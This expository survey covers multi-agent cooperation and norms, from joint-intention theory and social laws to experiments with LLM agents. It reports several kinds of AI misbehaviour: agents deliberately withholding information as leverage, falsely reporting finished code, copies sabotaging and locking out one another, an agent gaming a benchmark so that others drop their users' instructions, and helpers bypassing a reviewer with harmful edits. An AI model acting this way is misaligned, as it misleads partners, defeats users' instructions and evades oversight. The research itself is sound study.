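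The convoy can break up even if neither of these happens. If B stops because of engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to stop. Good intentions don't help, because each driver has to guess what the other has privately learned.

The remedy that Levesque and his co-authors propose is a joint commitment. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal if:

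- both believe that they have not reached it yet;
- both want to reach it;
- each keeps pursuing it until both believe that it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. An agent that discovers one of these things alone can stop pursuing the goal, but must then make sure that the other agent knows.

A joint intention is a joint commitment to carry out an action together, with both agents mutually believing throughout that they are doing so. Mutual means that each agent holds the belief, knows that the other holds it, and so on.

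The duty to tell the other agent makes silence informative. Until B signals, A can assume that B still needs a guide, so B can stop to look at the engine without A thinking that B has quit. An agent should also keep working when it merely suspects that its partner has given up, because the partner will tell it if the work is pointless. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) describe agents as accepting some overhead in exchange for sharing the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings. The theory assumes that agents can always eventually reach mutual belief, which may not be true if messages get lost.

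Agents that have made a joint commitment still have to work out how to divide the work. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) addresses this with the example of Kate and Dan, who are making dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes the lasagne, and they make the dessert together. They need to agree on a recipe for the whole dinner, at least in outline. They also need a plan for each course. Dan can plan the lasagne alone, but they have to plan the dessert together. Each also has to intend that the other succeeds. Dan doesn't need to know how Kate makes her appetiser, but this intention gives him a reason to raise the problem if they will both need the same pan at the same time.

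Milind Tambe built these ideas into working agents after watching teams fail without them. His agents flew simulated helicopters in a military training system. Hand-written coordination plans worked for two or three helicopters but failed in larger missions. In one case, the commander ended an engagement early and flew home without the rest of the company. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

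Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes the replacement, a set of about 300 general rules called STEAM. An agent that wants to start a team activity sends a request, and the joint intention forms only when every team-mate has confirmed. An agent that learns that the activity is over tells the others, which prevents the commander's mistake. A crashed scout can't send messages, so STEAM agents also monitor whether their team-mates are doing their parts, and reassign a role if its holder fails. Before sending a message, agents weigh the time and risk involved against the danger that the team will lose coordination. Tambe also used the same rules for a transport mission and a simulated football team.

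In STEAM, a programmer specified the agents' duties to one another. A language model has learned from many descriptions of human teamwork, but it may not act on such duties when its prompt states only a goal.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

Yadav and colleagues tested this in a setting where cooperating should be easy. Ten copies of a model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with a different share. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. Agents lose nothing by sending messages, and they keep a copy of any piece they send. A completed task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, but the prompt tells every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate.

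An agent that ignores a request therefore gains nothing and costs the group money. The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each can complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program that followed this policy completed 204, which the researchers used as the ceiling.

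To separate unwillingness from inability, they also automated half of the exchange. In one version, a program sent all the requests, and the agents had only to answer them and submit tasks. In the other, a program answered every request truthfully, and the agents had only to ask and submit. The results, as a share of the ceiling, were:

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
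|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests well but was bad at making them. OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern. They got more than 90% of the way to the performance ceiling when they didn't have to help anyone, but less than 20% when their main job was to help. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models understood the task and chose to withhold information.

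The agents' private notes support this conclusion for o3. The researchers searched 8,807 notes for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first, and found them in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game has no market. Some of these notes may reflect confusion. Another o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", but it would have kept its copy anyway. The prompt described sending as a way to "transfer" information, which may have suggested that the sender gives it up.

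The conclusion looks wrong for o3-mini. Its agents did far worse when a program wrote their requests than when they wrote their own, whereas an agent that is just unwilling to share should do about equally badly in both cases. o3-mini answered 76.5% of the automated requests, down from 94.6%. Missing replies compound because a task needs several pieces. If each of four pieces arrives with probability 0.765, all four arrive only about a third of the time. But the agents also submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which they had every piece, down from 95.4%. Unwillingness to help can't explain this, since submitting a task earns money for both the agent and the group. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes showed deliberate withholding, even though the runs they came from averaged just 27 completed tasks.

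Overload is a more likely explanation. At the start, each agent holds about a tenth of the information, so it is missing about seven of the pieces its two tasks require. The program requests all of them every round, so each agent has about seven requests to answer, and more if copies spread and the program sends requests to every holder. The published averages imply that o3-mini's agents exchanged about 450 messages per run normally and about 820 with automated requests, while completed tasks fell from 103 to 35. Automation removed the need to ask but also changed the agents' workload, so the test doesn't isolate willingness. The same problem affects the result for o3, whose agents submitted every task they could when replies were automated, but fewer than half when they had to answer requests themselves.

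The researchers then tried three remedies. One added explicit steps to the prompt: request what you need, send what others request, submit at once. Another paid an agent $1,000 for each piece it sent, a tenth of the value of a task. The third hid the agents' revenues from one another. The average numbers of completed tasks were:

| Model | No change | Explicit steps | Sharing bonus | Hidden scores |
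|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect if its agents had been holding back. That explanation fits GPT-5-mini less well, because it gained more from the explicit steps than from the bonus, even though the steps gave its agents no new reason to share. They may not have worked out that maximising the group's revenue meant answering every request. Hiding the scores helped several models, but this version also removed public system messages and the agents' records of their own earlier notes, so rivalry over scores may not have been the cause.

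Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its result, but with eight models, the test could have detected only a strong correlation. The experiment did show that several models widely used in 2025 fell far short even when they had a clear group goal and no reason to compete, and that three lines of instructions made up much of the shortfall for some of them.

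### Promises between coding agents

Software developers often have to change the same part of a program at the same time. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts pairs of coding agents in this position. In each of its 652 tasks, the two agents must add different features to a real open-source project. The features are compatible but usually involve overlapping code. Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy of the project, but it can message its partner at any time. A program then merges the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

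Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that built both features. The single agent had the advantage of seeing both descriptions, but the tasks can still be done when the work is divided. In the version of the study presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents under the same restrictions solved three out of ten. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs using the best models failed about half the time.

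On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline was inevitable if each extra agent brought an extra feature, but the actual rates fell faster than a constant success rate of 83% per agent would predict, which is about 69%, 57% and 47% for the same group sizes.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. Most models had fewer merge conflicts when their agents could communicate, but none had a significantly higher success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents mostly used messages to settle where each would edit, not what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values their code should use. Early planning helped agents avoid conflicts. Of the pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% had a merge conflict, compared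 with 51.5% of the other pairs.

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed attempts. They attributed 42% to wrong expectations, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. With so few cases, the ranking of the three causes is uncertain.

In one case of a broken commitment, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and reported that it had done so, but the merged code didn't contain the check. The partner couldn't access the agent's copy of the code and relied on the report. Under a joint commitment, an agent has to tell its partner when its part is finished. A false report can do more damage than silence because the partner stops considering that the work might be missing.

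Another problem is that agents form wrong expectations about what their partners will do. In a typical case, one agent announced where it would insert a block of code, and the other worked as if that code would never exist. Levesque and colleagues treat communication as the usual way for a team to reach mutual belief, but here the other agent received the message and didn't change its plans. Khatua and colleagues suspect that developers train models to distrust claims they can't check, which is sensible with users but unhelpful with a partner whose work they can't see. They have not tested this explanation.

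Successful pairs made more specific agreements. Both agents confirmed who would do what, much as STEAM agents confirm a request, and they named exact lines or files. Some proposed complete alternatives, so the partner only had to pick one. The researchers suggest making promises easier to check, for example by having agents paste the relevant code into their messages. Rewording the prompt helped only slightly.

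The difficulty also arises outside programming. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) had agents solve mazes together when each had only part of the information. Khatua and colleagues report that, in this work, models that could solve the mazes alone did worse when they had to collaborate.

### Larger groups and newer models

Anthropic's experiments in August 2026 included more recent models, all its own. In one experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable on the web. The 80-agent groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Groups running on newer models merged most of their changes, often by working in separate files.

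Anthropic also varied the instructions. One prompt told the agents to form teams and work together, another specified which teams to form, and a third made one agent chief executive. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that people couldn't follow. A high rate of merged changes therefore shows that the agents avoided interfering with one another's work, but it doesn't show that they achieved the goal.

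Groups do better when their members don't depend on one another. In a search for security flaws, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws, while independent agents found 21. The group generated about four times as much text and searched more of the code. Within the areas that the independent agents searched, the two methods were about equally efficient, but only 12 flaws were found by both. An agent that missed a flaw did not undermine the other agents' work.

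Another experiment required agents to combine what they knew. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three facts in favour of candidate A, and each also knows a different fact in favour of candidate B. Each agent alone has more reasons to choose A, but together they know four facts for B and only three for A. If they discuss only what they all know, they choose the wrong candidate. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile.

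Anthropic ran 400 such decisions per model, about hiring, investment and buying property. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups using the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the shared evidence favored the worse option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the other models could weigh the evidence. Their groups failed to combine it, either because agents didn't share the facts only they had or because the other agents stuck to the apparent consensus.

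Making agents more willing to believe one another would be a risky remedy. It would help a group take a lone dissenter seriously, but it would also make its members easier to deceive. In a separate test, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As that source lied more often, accuracy fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

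### Repairing plans before they fail

If agents are bad at deciding when to talk and what to talk about, a designer can build a system that decides for them. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) starts by defining a cooperative task by the conditions agents must meet. Enough agents with the right abilities must be in the right place, act at the same time, and already have any tools or materials the task requires. For example, a heavy block might move only if three agents push the same side at once. Because the conditions are explicit, the researchers can record which one the agents failed to meet.

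They tested teams in a game where agents gather resources and make tools, with more points for resources that are harder to get. The agents either worked without talking, followed a leader or discussed their plans in a fixed order. There was also a limit on real time, so thinking and talking left less time to act. With GPT-5.4, the averages over five runs were:

| | Score, 3 agents | Steps, 3 agents | Score, 6 agents | Steps, 6 agents |
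|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 809 | 100 | 691 | 68 |
| Leader | 267 | 68 | 230 | 46 |
| Discussion in order | 182 | 54 | 35 | 21 |

Agents that discussed their plans were less likely to pursue a resource without the tools it needed. But they completed fewer steps and earned less per step, partly because they tended to follow whoever spoke first and were slow to move on to more valuable resources. Scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 400 for the three agents that didn't communicate. The result also depends on the model. In teams of six running on the weaker Llama 4 Scout, a leader raised the average score from 33 to 51.

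Yang and colleagues therefore developed a method that starts a conversation between agents only when one seems necessary. Before the agents act, a program predicts whether their plans will meet the conditions of each task. If it predicts they won't, it opens a channel among the agents working on that task and tells them which condition is at risk. Those agents can then bring in others and revise their plans. In one run, three GPT-5.4-mini agents had gathered enough wood to make tools but kept collecting more. After the program opened a conversation, they turned to making tools and later reached stone and coal.

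The method improved task success in both games tested, but agents sent more messages and spent more time on decisions. Like STEAM, it uses general rules to decide when communication is worthwhile. But the program needs the conditions for success in advance. These are easy to specify in a game with fixed rules and much harder to specify in a software project, where agents may discover what they needed to agree on only when the merged code fails.

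### Copies with incompatible tasks

In all these experiments, the agents had compatible goals. Anthropic also gave three copies of the same model tasks that could not all be completed. Each copy had to rewrite the same Python program in a different programming language, on the same machine. At first, the copies had no information about each other. Anthropic did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

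With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Some runs ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Others ended when all but one agent gave up, or when all three agreed to a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some Mythos 5 runs an agent first locked the others out and later reversed this.

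The three agents had the same training and presumably the same general values, but their instructions gave them different objectives. Their shared training didn't prevent the conflict, though in the newest model it may have helped end it. Successful truces usually began when an agent recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions, not being hostile.

A truce between agents may not serve their users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the program's performance in each language and use the winning language. An agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions, although no user had agreed to the contest. In many other truces, the agents undid the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide.

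## Rules written in advance by a designer

Agents with different goals can share a building, a code base or a market if they all follow the same rules. Each agent then has to know what the others are allowed to do, but not what their goals are. Rules can also reduce the need for communication. If all robots keep to the right of a corridor, two that meet head-on can pass without negotiating.

### Social laws

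Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) formalized this idea in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. One example was a plan to fill a building at Stanford University with about 100 mobile robots, which different members of the department would program. No single programmer could foresee every encounter between robots, and robots that negotiated every encounter might get little else done. A social law is a compromise in which the designer forbids some actions in advance and leaves the rest to the programmers.

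Formally, a social law is a set of pairs (a, φ), each forbidding agents to take action a in any state where condition φ holds. The designer also chooses a set of focal states, which agents may start from or want to reach. The law is useful if, for any two focal states s₁ and s₂, an agent in s₁ has a lawful plan that is certain to reach s₂ as long as the other agents also obey the law. Other agents can block the plan if the law prohibits too little, but a law that prohibits too much, such as a ban on all movement to prevent collisions, leaves the agent with no plan.

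Shoham and Tennenholtz tested the idea on robots that move between the squares of an n × n grid and must never occupy the same square. If the robots can't sense one another, a very strict law can still prevent collisions by making every robot move constantly along the same fixed route, which winds through the whole grid and returns to its start. Each robot eventually passes every square, but on a 100 × 100 grid it needs 9,999 steps to reach the square just behind it.

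If robots can detect others one square away, a looser law works much better. One-way roads form a coarse network over the grid, with neighbouring roads running in opposite directions. The first robot to arrive at a junction goes first. Inside each block between the roads, robots follow a prescribed pattern that keeps them apart. A trip that would take t steps on an empty grid then takes at most about t + 2n, if the grid is large and the number of robots grows no faster than √n. A trip of 100 steps on the 100 × 100 grid would take at most roughly 300, ignoring terms that matter less as the grid grows. Robots can also choose their own destinations and the order they visit them in.

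In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) argue that designers should prefer the useful law with the fewest restrictions, because it leaves agents the most room to adapt when their goals or abilities change.

### Why a useful law is hard to find

Finding a useful law is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The problem is hard because each prohibition can help an agent in one situation and hurt it in another.

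In Shoham and Tennenholtz's proof, an agent has to pass through a series of stages. At each stage it can choose among three actions, and each action works only if the law forbids its opposite. If the law forbids "pull" so that "push" works at one stage, the agent may get stuck at a later stage where only "pull" could have worked. With 30 pairs of opposites, there are more than a billion ways to choose which action in each pair to forbid, and a choice that gets the agent through 29 stages may fail at the thirtieth.

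Finding suitable rules is still much easier than finding the best joint policy for a team whose information is scattered among its members, which is NEXP-complete. The designer has to find the rules only once, before the agents start work. The problem becomes tractable when an agent's state divides into parts, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few rules affect each part.

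The theory assumes that every agent obeys. That is safe for a convention such as keeping to the right, but a robot in a hurry could gain by ignoring the queue at a junction. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when agents have different designers, some designers may find it irrational to follow a law.

### How programs represent norms

Shoham and Tennenholtz's laws consist entirely of prohibitions. They express an obligation by forbidding every alternative, so a robot that must keep moving is one that may not stop. Their laws also have no place for sanctions, since nobody breaks them. Programs that have to reason about violations need a fuller description. Take the rule that a robot which borrows a shared tool must return it within ten minutes or lose access to the tool store for an hour:

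| Part of the norm | In this rule |
|---|---|
| Who it applies to | Any robot |
| Condition | The robot has borrowed a tool |
| Type | Obligation |
| Required action | Returning the tool |
| Deadline | Ten minutes after borrowing |
| Sanction | No access to the store for an hour |

A robot's obligation to return a tool begins when the rule's condition becomes true and ends when the robot returns the tool or the deadline passes. Without a deadline, nobody could show that the robot had broken the rule, because it might still return the tool later. A prohibition needs no deadline, since a single forbidden act breaks it.

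Deontic logic, the logic of duties, defines obligation, prohibition and permission using one operator. If O(p) means that p is obligatory, then p is prohibited when O(not p) is true and permitted when O(not p) is false. An agent doesn't violate a permission by not using it. Permissions matter mainly as exceptions, such as allowing a repair robot to keep a tool overnight.

### Preventing violations or putting a price on them

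A designer can make a violation impossible, for example by locking a tool store, or leave it possible and attach a sanction, such as a fine for late returns. Researchers call the first approach regimentation.

An agent that cares only about its own score breaks a rule when its gain exceeds the probability of detection times the penalty. Suppose a violation takes 10 points from other agents and the system detects half of all violations. A penalty of 20 then lowers the offender's score by 10 on average, which equals the harm. An agent that would gain 4 from the violation obeys, while one that would gain 30 breaks the rule and accepts the risk of the penalty. That violation raises total welfare by 20, if the penalty is just a deduction from the agent's score and not itself a loss of welfare. Making the violation impossible would have prevented that gain.

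Sanctions are therefore better when the designer can't foresee every good reason to break a rule, and when violations are easy to detect and their harm is limited. Regimentation is better when harm is severe or irreversible, or when violations are hard to detect. If the system detected only 1% of them, the penalty in the example would have to be 1,000. But regimentation requires a test that a program can apply before the agent acts, which is easy to write for a rule like "don't edit this file" but hard for one like "don't mislead a customer".

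Some limits apply only to combinations of actions. Suppose an insurer can safely take on 100 units of risk, and two agents each want to sign a contract that adds 60. The insurer can accept either contract but not both. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (Dong, 2025) handles such cases by extending the Dec-POMDP with rules that determine which joint actions the agents may take. Dong, who works for a reinsurance analytics company, reports that language model agents under these rules priced contracts more consistently than a single model did, though only in a synthetic test environment.

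A penalty also works only on an agent that tries to avoid it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that is told to get a good deal and also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent, with no score for either. Its instructions and training determine what matters to it. Penalties can even reduce cooperation. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), allowing agents to pay to punish one another lowered contributions to a common fund in four of nine models, whereas it raises them in human groups.

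### When two norms conflict

Suppose a hospital robot must deliver medicine within ten minutes and must not enter a corridor while someone is cleaning it. If the only route runs through that corridor, the robot can't obey both norms. If the designer has regimented both, the robot has no legal plan at all. It needs some way to decide which norm gives way:

- An exception can settle the conflict in advance. The looser traffic law on the grid forbids robots to stop, except behind a stationary robot or where another part of the law requires it.
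- A ranking can put one norm above the other, for example safety above punctuality. Lawyers also use general principles, such as preferring the more specific rule or the more recent one.
- Penalties can be compared. If late delivery costs 3 points and entering the corridor costs 50, the robot waits.

Breaking the delivery norm can also trigger another duty, such as telling the ward that the medicine will be late. None of these methods guarantees a good result. For example, the robot that compares penalties will wait even if the patient urgently needs the medicine, unless the designer anticipated this and set a higher penalty for the delay.

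### "What if everybody did that?"

Rules for language models can be ordinary sentences, so a designer doesn't have to define every state and action. The best-known early test of such a rule is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishery version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. The agents can therefore catch 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 each, without shrinking the stock. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons.

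Piatti and colleagues ran the fishery and two mathematically equivalent scenarios, about grazing and pollution, for up to 12 simulated months. GPT-4o sustained the resource for the full period in 53.3% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%, while most models never did. Adding a greedy newcomer after three months reduced GPT-4o's rate to 33.3%.

The researchers suspected that agents were not thinking through the effects of their choices, so they tried universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. In a sentence added to each agent's memory, they told it that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Groups then lasted four months longer on average.

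However, the sentence stated the safe amount as a number. It didn't only prompt the agents to imagine everyone acting alike, but also gave them the answer. A replication by Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, shows how much this could matter. The average numbers of months that the fishery lasted were:

| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
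|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |

The totals for GPT-4o-mini suggest that its agents adopted the limit of 10 tons a month as their catch. Without the sentence, each agent caught 20 tons in the first month, which emptied the lake. With it, each caught 120 tons over the year, which matches the limit.

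Curvo and colleagues also tested the reverse problem, in which agents sharing a house had to remove rubbish before it built up. The mathematics was the same, but most models, including GPT-4o-mini, now lasted the full 12 months without the extra sentence, so poor foresight can't fully explain the failures in the fishery. The researchers suggest that models have learned from human examples that people take turns at household chores.

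### Shared resources and newer models

Newer models do better in some versions of this problem. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents with equal power drew money from a pool that doubled each round. Groups running on GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o preserved the pool for all 12 rounds in every run, and o4-mini groups did so in 40% of runs. But the temptation was weak, because withdrawing $3 earned an agent 1 point and took 0.75 of a point from its share of the remaining pool, while a GovSim agent keeps its whole catch. When one agent could act last and take everything left, GPT-5 groups lasted less than four rounds on average.

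Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, simulated a fishery in which each of five agents needed 7 tons a month and could safely catch 10. Eight models, including ones from the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.4 families, got through 12 rounds without any agent starving in 52.5% of runs. When the agents could write and vote on binding laws, the figure was 75%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. In a lake too poor to feed everyone, the laws made almost no difference.

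The most recent models still fail under harder conditions. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of five identical agents on a harder version of the apple-picking game Harvest. The agents couldn't communicate and had to learn from experience how fruit colour and ripeness affected regrowth. Teams running on eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, all eventually exhausted the orchard. Even the strongest model's agents, who wrote about the dilemma in their notes, still overharvested, and they had neither a common limit nor a way to agree on one.

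A common method of dividing the resource can replace some of this information. Yuan and colleagues removed GovSim's universalisation sentence and its discussions. Agents that divided the catch by role had a total gain of 400, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict one another.

### Limiting the helper or the request

Norms that limit how much an agent may take guard against selfishness, but agents can also cause harm by helping. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) give two agents, Alice and Bob, separate tasks in a shared code base, with no common reward. Alice's task requires a change to a file that Bob owns and she can't edit. Her instructions are to send such changes to a reviewer, who approves only safe ones. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stops responding. Bob still has permission to edit the file, so he can bypass the review by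 making the change for her.

Agents running on four recent models did favours without being told to in 46.9% of tasks. Half of the tasks were traps, in which the obvious change would break software belonging to an absent team. In one trap, Alice's program needed pages of 1,000 items, and the agent Bob raised the limit from 100 to 1,000 for every program when he could have added a separate limit for hers. Every trap had a safe alternative, but 43.7% of the favours in trap tasks caused harm. Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually found the safe alternative, and at most 1.4% of its favours caused harm.

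The researchers then tried different rules with GPT-6 Luna, over 200 tasks for each version:

| Version | Tasks with a favour | Harmful favours in trap tasks | Alice completed her task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 86% | 44.7% | 86% |
| Send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 44.4% | 61% |
| Edit only what your own task needs | 0% | None | 0% |
| No shared message channel | 20% | 33.3% | 20% |

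The routing rule stopped Alice from asking Bob directly, but he could still read her requests to the reviewer in the shared channel, and he volunteered to help. The harm came from the helper's actions, which the rule did not restrict. Limiting each agent to its own task completely prevented such help. That limit was only an instruction in the prompt, so the result depends on the model following it. The comparison also covers only one model.

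As the last column shows, Alice never finished her work, although Bob could still do his. By Shoham and Tennenholtz's definition, the own-task rule isn't a useful law while the reviewer is absent, because it leaves Alice no way to reach her goal. In a separate test with the reviewer always present, favours disappeared and requesters completed 93% of their tasks. A strict limit on helpers therefore works well only if legitimate requests can reliably get approved.

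Softer measures preserved more of the help. In a version with only trap tasks, agents did favours in 77.5% of tasks, and 43.9% of those favours caused harm. A penalty for harm reduced these figures to 70.5% and 24.1%. Telling agents which of their earlier edits had broken something reduced the harmful share to 20.7%, while favours rose to 87%. The penalty also came with repeated reports of harm, so the experiment doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. Even in the best case, about a fifth of favours caused harm, which may be tolerable for a report template but not for a payment system. Choudhury and colleagues also propose allowing outside help whenever a reliable check shows it is safe, but they haven't tested this.

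### What developers tell their models about other agents

The designer of a particular system can write rules like these into a prompt. The companies that train the models also write general norms, which apply in every system that uses those models.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks Claude to treat the agents it works with much as it would treat colleagues. Claude should brief them properly, be courteous and assume reasonable good faith, but also raise concerns and stay appropriately guarded. If an agent isn't one of Claude's principals, the parties whose instructions it acts on, Claude should treat that agent's instructions as information, not commands. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests.

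The constitution also covers the risks of working in groups. If another agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, not as the approval itself. Claude should not go along with a group that drifts towards harm or deception, even if the group consists of its own copies. The constitution's test for a message between agents is whether the human principals would approve of it if they fully understood it.

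The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec deals with other agents mainly through a ranking of authority, in which OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. A later instruction normally replaces an earlier one at the same level. Text from tools, files and web pages has no authority by default, so the model can use a message that arrives this way as information but isn't bound by any instructions in it. The Model Spec also says that a model acting independently should stay within an agreed scope and limit its side effects.

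Both documents give more guidance on whom to obey than on how agents should share a limited resource or divide work. They also rely on training, which makes the intended behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Other systems add enforcement. In the fishing simulation in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents can report one another for breaking written norms, and the system can ban offenders.

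### One set of norms in every copy

Training the same norms into every copy of a model gives agents with different users some common expectations. If two honest copies negotiate, neither has to spend much effort checking the other's claims. Nobody has to draw up a contract first, and a norm that an agent follows for its own sake works even when no one is watching. These benefits are smaller when an agent can't tell whether it is dealing with a copy, or when the other agent comes from a company with different norms.

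Shared norms don't give the copies a shared objective, so they didn't stop Anthropic's three copies with incompatible tasks from sabotaging one another. They also don't determine which copy should do what. A norm such as "be considerate" doesn't specify which of 30 identical agents should choose a different branch name.

Copies can also misread a norm in the same way. Suppose an agent wrongly approves 1% of harmful actions, and a second agent with the same error rate checks its decisions. If their mistakes are independent, one harmful action in 10,000 gets past both. If the second agent is a copy that makes exactly the same mistakes, one in 100 does. Anthropic's constitution says that copies with the same weights make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound.

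Even if every copy applies its norms sensibly, together they can take too much. Suppose five agents in GovSim each decide that 12 tons is a moderate catch. Together they take 60 of the 100 tons of fish, and the remaining 40 grow back to only 80. If they take another 60 the next month, the remaining 20 grow back to 40, less than they plan to catch in the third month. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, argues on similar grounds that designers need to set rules for the group as well as train its members. In the fishery, such a rule could set a total catch of 50 tons and give each agent a share.

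## Norms that agents learn from and enforce on one another

When agents belong to different owners, there may be nobody with the authority to write rules for all of them. They can still develop norms if they punish one another. But punishing takes up an agent's time or reduces its reward, so each agent does better if the others do it.

### Norms about enforcing norms

Robert Axelrod modelled this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). By his definition, a norm exists to the extent that members of a group usually act in a certain way and often punish those they see acting otherwise.

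Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and set out its details. Each of 20 agents has a boldness and a vengefulness between 0 and 1. In every round, each agent gets one chance to defect. Each of the other 19 agents would see the defection with probability S, which varies from one occasion to the next, and the agent defects if its boldness is higher than S. A defector gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. An agent that sees a defection punishes it with a probability equal to its vengefulness. The defector then loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. After four rounds, agents that scored far above the average leave two copies, those that scored far below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Small random changes keep the population varied.

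A little vengefulness is enough to deter defection. If all agents are equally vengeful, a defector expects to lose 19 × S × V × 9 = 171SV through punishment. When S is 0.5, defecting stops being worthwhile once V exceeds 0.035, or about one punishment for every 28 defections an agent sees. But an agent that never punishes gets the same protection and avoids losing 2 each time it would have punished. In Axelrod's account, boldness fell at first because punishment was common. Vengefulness then declined because punishing lowered the punisher's own payoff, after which boldness rose again and the norm collapsed. According to *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, two of his five runs ended this way, while the other three ended with little defection and varying levels of vengefulness.

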